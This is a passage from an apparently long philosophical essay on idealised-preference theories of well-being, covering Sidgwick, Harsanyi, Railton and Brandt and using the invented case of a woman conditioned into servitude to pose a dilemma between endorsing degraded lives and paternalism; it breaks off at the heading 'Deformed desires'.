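# Idealised-preference theories of the good, conditioned selves, and the extrapolation of human values

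## What are idealised-preference theories of the good, and why do they not simply count what people want?

Philosophers of well-being ask what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is a narrower question than whether the life is admirable or benefits others. Many answers start from what the person wants, and the most influential of these are idealised-preference theories. They hold that a person's good is determined by what she would want under specified better conditions, rather than by what she happens to want now. Under these conditions she usually has full information, which means complete and vivid knowledge of her options and of what living each would be like, and she reasons soundly from it. The change from the actual person to the one whose wants count is called the idealisation procedure, and these theories differ mainly over what it includes.

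Most idealised-preference theories are forms of subjectivism about the good, the view that a person's attitudes make things good for her rather than merely detect what is good. Their chief rival is the objective-list theory, on which some things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whatever her attitudes to them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) finds it striking how many philosophers have converged on the idealised view. He lists John Rawls, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt among those who endorsed or developed it. Brandt tested a desire by whether it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts.

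### The simple desire theory

The simple desire theory, which involves no idealisation, holds that a thing is good for a person if and only if she wants it, and that the more strongly she wants it, the more she gains by getting it. Chris Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that, in the theory's standard form, the wanted thing only has to come about. The person need not feel satisfied or even hear of it.

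The best-known counterexample to this theory comes from Bernard Williams, who devised it for a discussion of reasons for action. A man wants a gin and tonic. He thinks the bottle beside him contains gin, but it contains petrol, and he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Drinking it would satisfy that desire but do him no good.

A defender of the simple theory could reply that it should count only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. The man wanted that liquid only as a way of getting gin, so his mistake, as Sobel points out, was about means. There is also a separate reason to exclude desires for means. If a woman wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip, she gains nothing from a snowfall after she has cancelled the trip.

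The amendment does not deal with every mistaken desire. Heathwood imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe cherry allergy. The usual response is to idealise and count only what he would want if he knew about the allergy, which presumably would not include the pie. Heathwood prefers to leave the theory unchanged. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the person who craves it but bad for him overall, because the illness frustrates so many of his other desires, such as the desire to go for a hike. This reply has the advantage of not relying on a guess about what an informed person would want, since he might still crave the pie.

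That reply relies on counting consequences, so it is weaker when the desired thing itself disappoints. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, compared such an object to the "Dead Sea apple", which turns to dust and ashes in the mouth. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The theory also misses things that would be good for people who don't want them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, and has no wish to, might love it.

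Even these cases do not strictly require idealising preferences. Donald Hubin holds that if a person is disappointed when she gets something, that is a sign that she never had a basic desire for it, only for something she expected it to bring. Sobel concedes that a theory of actual desires built on this idea may fit the cases about as well as an idealised one. Most philosophers in the field have nonetheless chosen to idealise, following an approach that starts with Sidgwick.

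### Sidgwick's forecast and Harsanyi's true preferences

Sidgwick reached his formula by correcting two faults in the simple theory. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects, but they are not "fore-felt", so they don't weaken his desire as much as they should. The forecast must therefore be emotional as well as intellectual. A prudent man also learns to stifle his desires for things he cannot get by trying, such as perfect health or fine weather, yet he does not think those things any less good. The measure must therefore be how strongly he would desire a thing if he judged it attainable. Sidgwick combined these corrections to define the *desirable* as what a person would desire, with a strength proportioned to its desirability, if he thought he could attain it and had a perfect forecast of what having it would be like.

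This deals with one object at a time. To define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick had to include the consequences of every course of action open to that person. A lack of regret does not show that a man has acted for his good, because some conduct changes what people want, and among its worst effects is that it makes them want their lesser good more than their greater. Such a man may live until death "the life of a contented pig" and regret nothing. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of all his options and adequately realised them in imagination at the present moment. The word "now" makes his good depend on what he would desire before the change. It is much less clear how the definition helps with a man who has already become the contented pig.

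Sidgwick thought this account intelligible and admissible, and he noted that it contains only facts about what someone would desire, with no value judgement. But he believed that common sense treats the calm desire for one's own good as having authority over other desires, so he preferred to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This definition adds a standard, reason, that the facts about the person's desires do not supply.

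The economist John Harsanyi came to the subject because he needed to know which preferences should count when adding up people's welfare. He started from a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. To explain how people can nonetheless want things that are bad for them, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person shows in his behaviour from his "true" preferences. The true ones are those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

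In later work, Harsanyi spoke of "informed" preferences instead. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi then considered a harder case, that of a drug addict. If the addict decides, after careful thought about the facts, that he would be better off without the drug, then giving it up is in his true interest, however often his will fails him. Harsanyi also accepted that keeping the habit would be in the addict's true interest if he decided, after equally careful thought, that he would be better off that way.

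Harsanyi complicated this deference by also refusing to count "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands dozens of times a day or tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. More information would not necessarily remove either. Harsanyi excluded the compulsion because it conflicts with the man's true preferences "at a deeper level", so the requirement depends on some way of telling which level is deeper.

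### Railton's turn to advice

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and faultless instrumental rationality (skill in fitting means to ends). The improved person is A+. Sidgwick and Harsanyi both ask what the improved person would want, but Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. In a companion article of the same year, quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Railton says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" from such a standpoint.

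His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear fluids and what will happen if the dehydration continues. He would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids, or at least to act as though he did.

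The change of question makes little difference in the case of milk and water, but it matters a great deal where the improvement itself alters what a person needs. An essay that the pseudonymous writer crazy88 co-wrote for the discussion site LessWrong in 2012 gives an example. Someone wants to see a film, and it would be good for her to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self has no desire to look up the times because she already knows them. If only the informed self's desires for herself counted, checking the times would not be good for the actual woman. But the informed self would want her uninformed self to check them. Railton makes the same point about knowledge generally. A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to want some.

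The two questions also have different answers in the opposite case, when the improved self enjoys things that the actual person cannot. According to Heathwood, James Griffin observed that giving him caviar before he had trained his palate would do him no favour. A fully informed Griffin might love caviar and still advise against serving it to the actual Griffin. Shemmer's example is an unschooled labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's appetite for a hard mathematical problem is weak evidence of what would make the labourer's life good.

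Philosophers use the term "ideal advisor" for the improved version of a person who is asked what she would want her actual self to want or pursue. One difficulty is that the advisor may not want what is good for her actual self. Shemmer notes that if I want my neighbour to sweep our shared path more often, my desire reflects my goals and shows nothing about what is good for my neighbour. An advisor who wanted leisure for himself and drudgery for his actual self would be perverse, and his advice would not make the drudgery any better for that self. Railton's wording gives some protection, because A+ has to imagine standing in A's place, but the protection is not complete. Heathwood imagines an advisor so contemptuous of his former ignorance that he would want to be shot if he were ever like that again. Nor can the theorist simply require the advisor to be benevolent, because being benevolent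 towards someone means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

### Making something good and detecting that it is

Even if an ideal advisor would recommend all and only what is good for a person, we could still ask whether the recommendation makes those things good or the advisor recommends them because they already are. Sobel says that idealised wants ground a person's good in the first case and merely track it in the second. Wants that merely track it are like a watch, an example he takes from David Enoch, who doubts that subjectivists have any good reason to idealise. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, whereas if the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong.

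The two sides can largely agree on which things are good while disagreeing about why. Harsanyi and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon accept roughly the same list, which includes friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishment. Scanlon thinks people desire friendship because they understand that it is good for them, whereas Harsanyi thinks it has intrinsic value for humans because they desire it. He infers this from an imagined case of solitary creatures with no desire for company and no capacity to enjoy it. They might see the practical use of having helpers nearby, but friendship would have no intrinsic value for them.

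Railton's view is harder to classify. On his account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie himself, including his dehydration, his present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. Railton calls these facts the reduction basis. He compares the advisor to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and therefore assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. The physicist's judgement reflects the objective probability rather than creating it. Likewise, the advisor detects facts about Lonnie's make-up and circumstances, rather than an item on an objective list, so Lonnie's good would change if his make-up changed enough.

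Whether informed wants detect what is good for a person or make it good matters most when her wants are fundamentally distorted. Years of pressure might teach a woman to want very little, and she might still want very little after learning everything about her options. If her informed wants only detect what is good for her, she may be wrong about it, and a critic can try to say what she has failed to notice. If they make things good for her, there is nothing for her to have missed. A subjectivist who finds that conclusion unacceptable can change the idealisation procedure, but he needs a reason for the change besides his dislike of what she wants.

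### What draws people to these theories

Idealised-preference theories appeal partly because they allow that a person can be mistaken in what she wants without letting anyone else overrule her. Sobel argues that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, so correcting her picture of the option is a way of taking the desire seriously. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers cleanse her palate between flavours. They can design every step without a view on which flavour ought to win. Railton adds that a person who wonders whether something she wants is really good for her usually suspects that she knows too little about it or has been swayed too much by one vivid feature. Learning that she would still want herself to want it if she had all the facts goes some way towards settling the doubt.

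Idealised-preference theories also appeal because they link a person's good to what she cares about. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage her at all, even when she was rational and aware. James Fanciullo illustrates this thought in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* with the example of Ann, who finds her job meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It seems absurd to insist that these things are good for her. But he argues that Railton's thought requires less than many philosophers have supposed. Ann lacks any positive feeling in connection with these things, and a theory can take account of that without holding that something can be good for a person only if she desires or values it. Infants, who value nothing in the relevant sense, still have a good. If Fanciullo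 is right, hedonists and objective-list theorists can accept Railton's thought too, so it favours idealised-preference theories less than their defenders have supposed.

The third attraction is that these theories need only facts about what people would want, with no separate list of values to defend. Shemmer traces the whole tradition, from Hobbes onwards, to despair over repeated failures to find a notion of goodness that does not depend on desire. But without such a list, the theorist has nothing to appeal to when the results are repugnant. Railton admits in a footnote that some people may have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. We can call a cruel desire morally bad, or a philistine one aesthetically worthless, but he thinks it wishful to insist that such things could never be part of anyone's good. Some people, he says, might be "put together" in a way that makes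 such things essential to their flourishing, though he does not explain in the footnote how they came to be that way.

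## How does the dilemma about conditioned selves arise?

Railton's footnote leaves open how some people come to need repulsive things in order to flourish. Sometimes other people have made them that way by conditioning, which is the shaping of desires by reward, deprivation, repetition or pressure that does not work by giving the person reasons. A schematic version of idealised-preference theories shows why conditioning causes them trouble:

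> *x* is good for A if and only if I(A) wants *x* for A.

A is the actual person, I is the idealisation procedure, and I(A) is the person it produces from A. In Sidgwick's version, I supplies a perfect forecast. In Harsanyi's, it supplies the facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. In Railton's, I(A) is A+, and the formula includes the words "for A" because A+ has to want things for A in A's actual circumstances. If I changes nothing and only A's wants for herself count, the formula becomes the simple desire theory. Subjectivists add that *x* is good for A *because* I(A) wants it.

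The formula puts no limit on which procedure I stands for. If I were a course of brainwashing that left A wanting only to polish her captor's boots, the formula would imply that polishing them was good for her. Nobody accepts that, so a theorist has to say which procedures are admissible, and what counts as good for A then depends on the answer. Beliefs are easier to correct in a neutral way. Noggle (1999) points out in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that a correct belief is simply a true one, but there is no similar test for a correct personality trait. To pick out the right traits, a theorist would already have to know what makes a life go well, which is what the formula was meant to tell us.

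### From correcting beliefs to changing the person

A cautious theorist might try to let the idealising procedure correct only a person's information. Noggle argues that it is hard to stop there, because each correction leads to another. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so the procedure should remove false beliefs. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so it should also fill in what he doesn't know. Another man may believe his friends when they truthfully tell him that opera would enrich his life, yet feel no desire to go until he has heard some, and he may need training before he can appreciate it. Someone else is too impatient to appreciate being a parent but might find it immensely rewarding if he were more patient, so the procedure has to change his character to take that into account.

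Once a person's character can change, the facts no longer settle how it should change. Noggle remarks that he might want a life of asceticism and meditation if he became more spiritual, or an MBA if he became more worldly. A neutral procedure would have to consider every option from the standpoint of every character and ideology he could come to have, including those of a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. He sees no non-circular way to count one and exclude the other. The reasoning that began with a cat allergy therefore ends up allowing conversion, a large change in basic desires that the person approves of afterwards.

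Railton's advisor need not recommend opera to someone without the training to enjoy it. But he still has to decide whether to recommend the training, and that raises the question of character again.

Returning to actual desires does not fully solve the problem. A theorist who counts only those desires can say that a cat would be good for Dave because it would provide the companionship he already wants. Noggle applies the same principle to someone who wants a minor political career. If that person converted to extreme racism, joined the Ku Klux Klan and rose to its upper ranks, he would have such a career. The principle therefore implies that the conversion would be good for him, which Noggle calls intolerable.

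### Two places where distortion can enter

Conditioning can affect either the person, A, or the idealising procedure, I, in the expression I(A). If A is already conditioned, even a flawless procedure may preserve her distorted desires, and if she is not, the procedure may condition her.

An invented case contains both. Bridget's parents raised her to want only to serve. They praised her when she waited on her brother and turned cold when she asked for anything for herself. They told her no lies, and she grew up knowing that other women had professions and enjoyed them, but their lives did not appeal to her. At thirty-nine she keeps house for her brother, and all her basic desires concern his comfort. At forty she spends a year in a remote community that teaches that personal attachments are worthless and only obedience to its rule matters. The members recite this doctrine for hours a day,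 sleep little and see no outsiders. The doctrine contains no factual claim that anyone could refute, and Bridget makes no logical error. By the end of the year she is indifferent to her brother, wants only to obey the rule, and is grateful for what has happened to her.

Bridget at thirty-nine has the kind of desires that Superson discusses in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005). Superson argues that the traditional tests, with conditions such as full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude "deformed" desires, including women's slavish desires. Bridget at forty-one is closer to Noggle's monk and neo-Nazi, whose outlooks come from the transformation itself.

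A safeguard against one of these distortions can make the other worse. Sidgwick defined a person's good by what he would desire *now*, before his choices change him. Applying this definition to Bridget at thirty-nine would stop the community from redefining her good, but her good would then depend on desires her parents instilled. To free her from her upbringing, a procedure would have to replace almost everything she wants for its own sake, and a procedure that can do that can also replace it with something worse.

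### The argument

The dilemma can now be set out in steps:

1. Some processes change a person's basic desires without giving her a false belief or causing a slip in logic.
2. An idealised-preference theory must either count all the desires that such processes produce or discount some of them.
3. If it counts them all, it will sometimes imply that a degraded life is good for the person living it.
4. If it discounts some, it needs a standard for deciding which.
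5. The person's own attitudes cannot supply that standard, because they are themselves products of such processes.
6. A standard from outside the person risks paternalism, because it may impose someone else's view of a good life on her.
7. So the theory must either endorse some degradation or risk paternalism.

"Discounting" covers both parts of I(A), since a theorist can set aside a desire that A already has or exclude a process from I. Without premise 5, the person might supply the standard herself, and premise 6 would never apply. But premise 5 is open to doubt, because a person's attitudes do not all have the same history and some of them may be fit to judge the others.

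### What the dilemma implies for Bridget

Suppose Bridget gets full information at thirty-nine. She learns in vivid detail what it would be like to be a geologist or to live alone by the sea, and she still wants only to keep her brother comfortable. If that desire counts towards her good, service is good for her, and a friend who persuaded her brother to hire a housekeeper would harm her. If it doesn't count, the theorist has to say what she would want without her upbringing. A Bridget with no upbringing would have hardly any desires, so the theorist has to imagine a different childhood for her. One childhood might have produced a nun and another a bond trader, and nothing about the actual Bridget determines which childhood to imagine.

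Now suppose that I includes the year in the community. Then what is good for Bridget, who is still in her brother's kitchen, is to leave him and submit to the rule. Railton's requirement that the advisor imagine standing in her actual position does little to prevent this result, because the converted Bridget, imagining herself back in that kitchen, would want herself to join. The converted Bridget also approves of the year, but her approval is poor evidence that the year improved her, because the year produced it.

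The theorist may instead exclude the year because it worked by repetition and pressure. He then has to explain why he doesn't also exclude musical training, which involves hours of scales and depends on a teacher's praise. Even if he can explain this, excluding the year only returns the judgment of Bridget's good to the woman her parents trained.

The difficulty arises even when the doctrine is benign. The community might have used the same recitation and lack of sleep to convince Bridget that her life matters as much as her brother's. Many people who would disqualify a year of training in obedience would be tempted to accept a year of this training, which suggests they are judging the process by its result.

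### Which premise each reply denies

The most optimistic reply is to reject premise 1, at least for cases as severe as Bridget's. On this view, such conditioning always depends on some mistake, perhaps about what the person is capable of, and accurate information would undo it. The description of Bridget stipulates that she has made no such mistake, but a defender can question whether a real person could fit it.

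Other replies let the conditioned desires count and deny that the result is as bad as premise 3 suggests. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that theorists should not use idealised conditions to erase or replace adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. It also argues that a subjectivism without such conditions can still explain why these people's well-being should not be restricted to satisfying their adaptive preferences. According to Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Heathwood replies that a desire can be defective with respect to virtue or dignity without being defective with respect to welfare. Bridget's service might then be undignified but still good for her.

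Shogenji himself holds that a life goes well at a moment to the extent that the conditions the person is aware of match those she values at that moment. When a choice will alter someone's values, he recommends comparing how satisfied she would be in each outcome, judged by the values she would have there. He uses this to explain why a musician's life can be better than one of indolence that ends in boredom, even for someone who now values the two equally. But if the converted Bridget would be more content under the rule than she is in the kitchen, the same comparison favours the conversion.

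Noggle rejects premise 5. He distinguishes the central commitments that make someone the person she is from her peripheral desires, and he allows idealisation to correct only the latter. That would rule out Bridget's year in the community, which replaced her central commitments, but it would leave the influence of her upbringing in place, because service is her central commitment. Noggle accepts such results. He thinks a theory of well-being should allow even evil people to flourish by satisfying evil desires, and that what sort of person to be is largely a question for moral and aesthetic ideals.

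Two groups oppose Premise 6. The first group proposes a formation rule, which counts or discounts a preference by how it came about. They hope that such a rule can come from outside the person without containing any view of how she should live. The second group, objective-list theorists, accept that their standard contains such a view, but they can answer that judging Bridget's life to be bad for her does not give anyone permission to interfere with it.

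### Repugnant verdicts and missing explanations

Idealised-preference theories face two charges that are easily confused. The first is that their verdict on someone like Bridget is repugnant. The second is that a subjectivist cannot explain what is wrong with that verdict, because on his view her informed wants determine what is good for her.

Either charge can hold without the other. A theorist who accepts that service is good for Bridget can fully explain his verdict by saying that she wants it with full knowledge of the alternatives, but the verdict will still repel many people. If he adds a rule that nobody may come out of the procedure wanting only to serve, he avoids the repugnant verdict but has no explanation for the rule. David Enoch's objection to idealising is of this second kind. As Sobel sets it out, Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised theories give the right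 answers, but objects that many different theories could be made to fit the same answers, so a good fit is not enough to recommend one. He exempts theorists who offer their account as a revision of our ordinary concept of value, as many prominent subjectivists do.

Sobel replies that anyone who wanted to rig the results would hardly choose full information, since it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want. This is a good defence of adding information, but not of removing the effects of conditioning. Sobel's reason for idealising is that it gives a person an accurate understanding of her options, and he concedes that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it cannot do so. If Bridget already understands what a geologist's life would be like, his reason no longer supports correcting her desires.

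The weight that the repugnance itself should carry is also disputed. Shogenji gives intuitive verdicts no role in choosing between theories of well-being. He argues that conceptions of a good life differ strikingly between populations, and he doubts that anyone's intuition gives special access to the truth about value. If he is right, premise 3 may describe what these theories imply without counting against them. Anyone who continues to think that Bridget's desires are defective for her own good would still need an explanation. Shogenji sets out to show that a subjectivist can treat some values as defective without alienating the person or being arbitrary. As a first approximation, he counts a value as defective if pursuing it will predictably change the person's values in a way that leaves her dissatisfied. Bridget's desires are not defective by that test if she stays content with a life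 of service.

Superson tries to explain the defect by drawing on Kant. She proposes that the features of deformed desires themselves make it irrational for an agent who appreciates her equal worth to adopt them. Bridget's mistake would then be failing to appreciate her own worth. A subjectivist can use this explanation only if Bridget could discover her equal worth by becoming better informed. If she would first have to accept it as a value, it is a standard from outside her.

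## Would accurate information undo conditioning that has already happened?

If accurate information undid the effects of conditioning, the dilemma would hardly arise. We wouldn't have to decide whether to discount Bridget's conditioned desires, because they would fade as she learned the facts, and whatever she wanted afterwards would determine her good. Richard Brandt developed this hope in detail in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought we could replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire, and he proposed a procedure for telling which desires are rational.

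### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", although no clinic offers it as a treatment. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt studied real therapies and kept only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. A person takes one of her basic desires and repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it survives this and irrational if it fades. A desire that she lacked at first also counts as rational if the exercise would produce it.

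In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) gives the example of someone who wants children, who would have to picture the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles repeatedly. Hubin supposes there are also things to be said for having children. Picturing the consequences repeatedly and vividly could supply the emotional side of the forecast that Sidgwick wanted.

In Brandt's procedure, nobody may influence the person through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or by putting her into an artificial state such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. A therapist could describe a geologist's working day to Bridget in great detail, but he couldn't tell her that she deserved such a life or praise her for wanting it.

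Brandt thought that facts could change even basic desires because people acquire many of these desires by association. Piper (2013) reconstructs the theory of learning he relied on in "Brandt's Instrumentalism", a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. She starts with classical conditioning, in which a neutral experience accompanies a pleasant one until we respond to both in the same way. In what Brandt called direct conditioning, we begin to avoid something pleasant because the thought of it has so often occurred alongside something unpleasant. We also come to like things that resemble what we already like, which Brandt called stimulus generalisation.

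People can unlearn these associations, and Piper describes three ways. Counterconditioning replaces the pleasant experience with an unpleasant one. Inhibition stops the pairing, so the response gradually fades. In discrimination, which matters most for Brandt's argument, a person reminds herself how the thing she wants differs from the things she associates with it. Discrimination requires only attention to the facts, so it suits a procedure that excludes rewards and punishments.

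Piper illustrates discrimination with a man who, as an infant, came to associate condensed milk with being nurtured. He now craves it so much that he neglects his friends. If he reminds himself often enough that he can get affection from friends without milk, the craving should weaken. Similarly, a woman whose parents punished her for playing may shrink from all relaxation and humour until she fully understands that the punishment came from her parents and is not part of play. Brandt would call both the craving and the aversion irrational.

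He expected the procedure to remove four kinds of desire. Some rest on false beliefs, as when a man wants to become a stockbroker to satisfy his parents, then discovers that they care more about his happiness than his financial security. Others come from advertising or cultural bias, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that would actually be satisfying. Some come from generalising from an untypical case, as when one bite makes a person wary of all dogs. The rest come from severe early deprivation, since a childhood of poverty may produce a drive to accumulate wealth, and a childhood of neglect a drive for recognition. The would-be stockbroker wants the job only as a means of satisfying his parents, so almost any theory could correct his desire. Desires that come from deprivation are a much harder test, and they are the most like Bridget's.

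### Conditioning that does not extinguish

Piper doubts that desires of this last sort would disappear. A man who grew up poor may reflect on his childhood and want a wealthy lifestyle all the more, because his history gives him a reason to congratulate himself. Or the desire may be so deep in his character that nothing will remove it. She suggests that Brandt needed to explain how information becomes connected with a person's emotions and memories, since people can recite a fact without it affecting what they do.

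Brandt accepted that the procedure would sometimes fail. Sennett reports him as saying that a person may have desires "so firmly learned at an early age" that they resist extinction, and as concluding that such desires are rational. Sennett applies this to a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself, and to an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If their cravings survive repeated exposure to the facts, then on Brandt's account the cravings are rational. A defender might say that such people have not really taken in the facts, but Sennett answers that this is speculation at best, and at worst assumes what it is supposed to prove.

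Piper traces the same result to Brandt's account of relevance, on which information is relevant to a desire only if it affects that desire. Suppose a drinker reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, and his desire for oblivion does not weaken at all. The article is then irrelevant to whether his desire is rational, even if other people think it pertinent.

Sennett considers adding a third category, non-rational desires, for those the procedure leaves untouched. Desires it would create or strengthen could count as rational, and those it would alter as irrational. Brandt would then not have to call the alcoholic's craving rational, but a theory of a person's good would still have to include or exclude non-rational desires. If it includes them, drinking is still good for the alcoholic to the extent that he craves it. If it excludes them, it also excludes every ordinary liking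 that information doesn't affect.

According to Sennett, Norman Daniels thought Brandt's procedure too weak and wanted to use more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. The available techniques include drugs and behaviour modification by reward and punishment, so this would mean using further conditioning to correct earlier conditioning. Someone would also have to know which desires are mistaken before the treatment starts, which is what Brandt designed his procedure to find out.

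### Innocent desires that would fade

Brandt's procedure can also remove desires that seem healthy. Piper objects that the procedure is itself a method of deconditioning, and that almost any learned desire is open to it. Anything a person wants differs in some details from the things through which she learned to want it, so she can always dwell on the differences. Brandt remarked that if a desire were irrational whenever such reminders could *conceivably* weaken it, the irrational desires would include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it".

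Piper answers that this distinction is not genuine, because "would" still refers to what we can conceive of happening, and we can conceive of either sort of desire fading. Her conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A wine glass and a steel cup could both conceivably shatter on a stone floor, but only the glass would, and that is a fact about the glass even if nobody ever drops it. Piper's more damaging point is that the distinction would have been genuine if Brandt had asked which desires *will* fade, but he would then have had to wait and see. He could not have said in advance which desires are rational, as he needed to do to defend benevolent ones. Asking which desires *would* fade does not remove that difficulty, because it is hard to know the answer without trying the procedure.

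Even if Brandt's distinction holds, it sorts desires by how firmly they are fixed. A woman's affection for her mother would pass if it were strong enough to withstand repeated analysis, and so would a craving for condensed milk. The procedure is poor at detecting conditioning because thorough conditioning tends to produce firmly fixed desires.

A change in desire under the procedure also does not show that the facts supplied a reason for it. Sennett points out that repetition, vividness and good timing are not evidence, and that people do not normally need them to form a justified belief. Many of the therapies that Brandt drew on also used relaxation, perhaps because it makes people more receptive, so it is unclear how much the facts alone changed. Drugs and conditioning can alter desires too. A behaviourist could take this to show that desires are merely conditioned responses, just as Brandt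 took the effect of information to show that they respond to facts and logic.

Hubin makes this complaint more precise by distinguishing whether a desire *would* survive the facts from whether it *should*. Suppose someone wants tripe for dinner but would lose her appetite if she kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from, and a man wants to spend his life with someone but would lose that desire if he knew every thought she has ever had. These desires would fade because of squeamishness or insecurity, and Hubin thinks that is no reason to give up the meal or the partner. In his most extreme example, full awareness of the facts sets off an electrochemical state in the brain that destroys the capacity for desire, which would show nothing about the original desire. Allan Gibbard also objected to the way Brandt's procedure treats harmless desires.

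We can easily say when a desire should fade if it depends on another desire. Hubin describes a friend who wants to buy shares in a company called Megamotors to make money. The shares are about to crash, so she should lose interest in them, because buying them would not make her money. Hubin thinks no such explanation is available for basic desires. We can examine their causes, content and consequences, but there are no reasons for them that the facts could undermine. Hubin is asking whether a desire gives someone a reason to act, not whether satisfying it benefits her. But anyone who tries to improve on Brandt with a theory of well-being faces the same problem. If they claim that a conditioned desire should not survive full information, they need a standard for basic desires that the information does not provide.

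### Sour grapes and false beliefs

Some preferences do rest on a mistake, including many that people form by adjusting to hardship. Jon Elster's model of an adaptive preference is the fable of a fox who finds that he can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and no longer wants them. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that the fox's new preference comes from his belief that he can't have the grapes, not from anything about the grapes themselves. Elster objects that such changes undermine the fox's autonomy, but that is a separate question from whether learning the truth would reverse them.

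Accurate information probably would undo the conditioning if the fox has talked himself into a false belief about the taste, since he could correct it by tasting one grape. But while the grapes remain out of reach, he has a motive to find some other fault with them. Sidgwick's assumption of attainability helps here because a fox who believed he could reach the grapes would have no need to disparage them.

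An older fox who has lived under the vine for years may know that the grapes are sweet but have lost his taste for sweet things, so that he would leave them alone even if they fell at his feet. He has no false belief to correct. Hubin gives an example of a desire that has become detached from the belief it started with. A woman has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She first wanted to do it to get water, but explaining the plumbing to her would not remove the desire. Hubin stresses that whether a desire is basic depends on its present relation to a person's other beliefs and desires, whatever its history. So correcting a belief helps only if the desire still depends on that belief. Otherwise the information has to work by weakening an association, and it may not be strong enough to do so.

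The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found similar adjustments among people in severe deprivation. Sen argued that such people often reduce their desires to what seems feasible, so measuring welfare by desire or contentment makes them look better off than they are. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Far more widowers than widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although Sen regarded widows as an especially deprived group. A widow who thinks she is well when she is ill has made an ordinary factual mistake that a doctor can correct.

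Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a case that is harder to classify. She met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished and had apparently felt no anger about their conditions. If they had always wanted to be healthy and only needed to learn about nutrition and what the authorities could provide, an idealised-preference theory handles their case well. But they may also have had to start seeing themselves as people with a claim to clean water. If so, the programme changed their values as well as their beliefs, and Brandt's procedure could not have reproduced that change without the evaluative language he ruled out.

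The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes a similar disagreement over two other women in Nussbaum's work. Jayamma accepts a job with low pay and poor working conditions because she believes it is her lot in life. Vasanti stays for years in an abusive marriage. Nussbaum thinks that neither woman sees herself as having rights that others are violating. Harriet Baber replies that both may be making the best of a bad situation. She points out that Jayamma would grab a raise if offered one. On Baber's view, Vasanti prefers a package that includes a home and basic necessities along with the abuse, but has no preference for the abuse itself.

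If Baber is right, hardship has limited what these women can get without distorting what they want, and a raise would be good for Jayamma even on the simple desire theory. She might benefit from hearing about other jobs, but her basic desires need no repair. If Nussbaum is right, the women lack a conception of themselves. Someone could tell Jayamma her legal rights in neutral language, but telling her that she has a moral right to better treatment counts as accurate information only if there are such moral truths, and a subjectivist may not think there are. Baber treats the disagreement as empirical and warns against assuming in advance that such women are either uninformed or coolly calculating. Outward behaviour can't settle the disagreement, because a woman who has adjusted her desires and a woman who is making do may accept the same job.

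### Deformed desires

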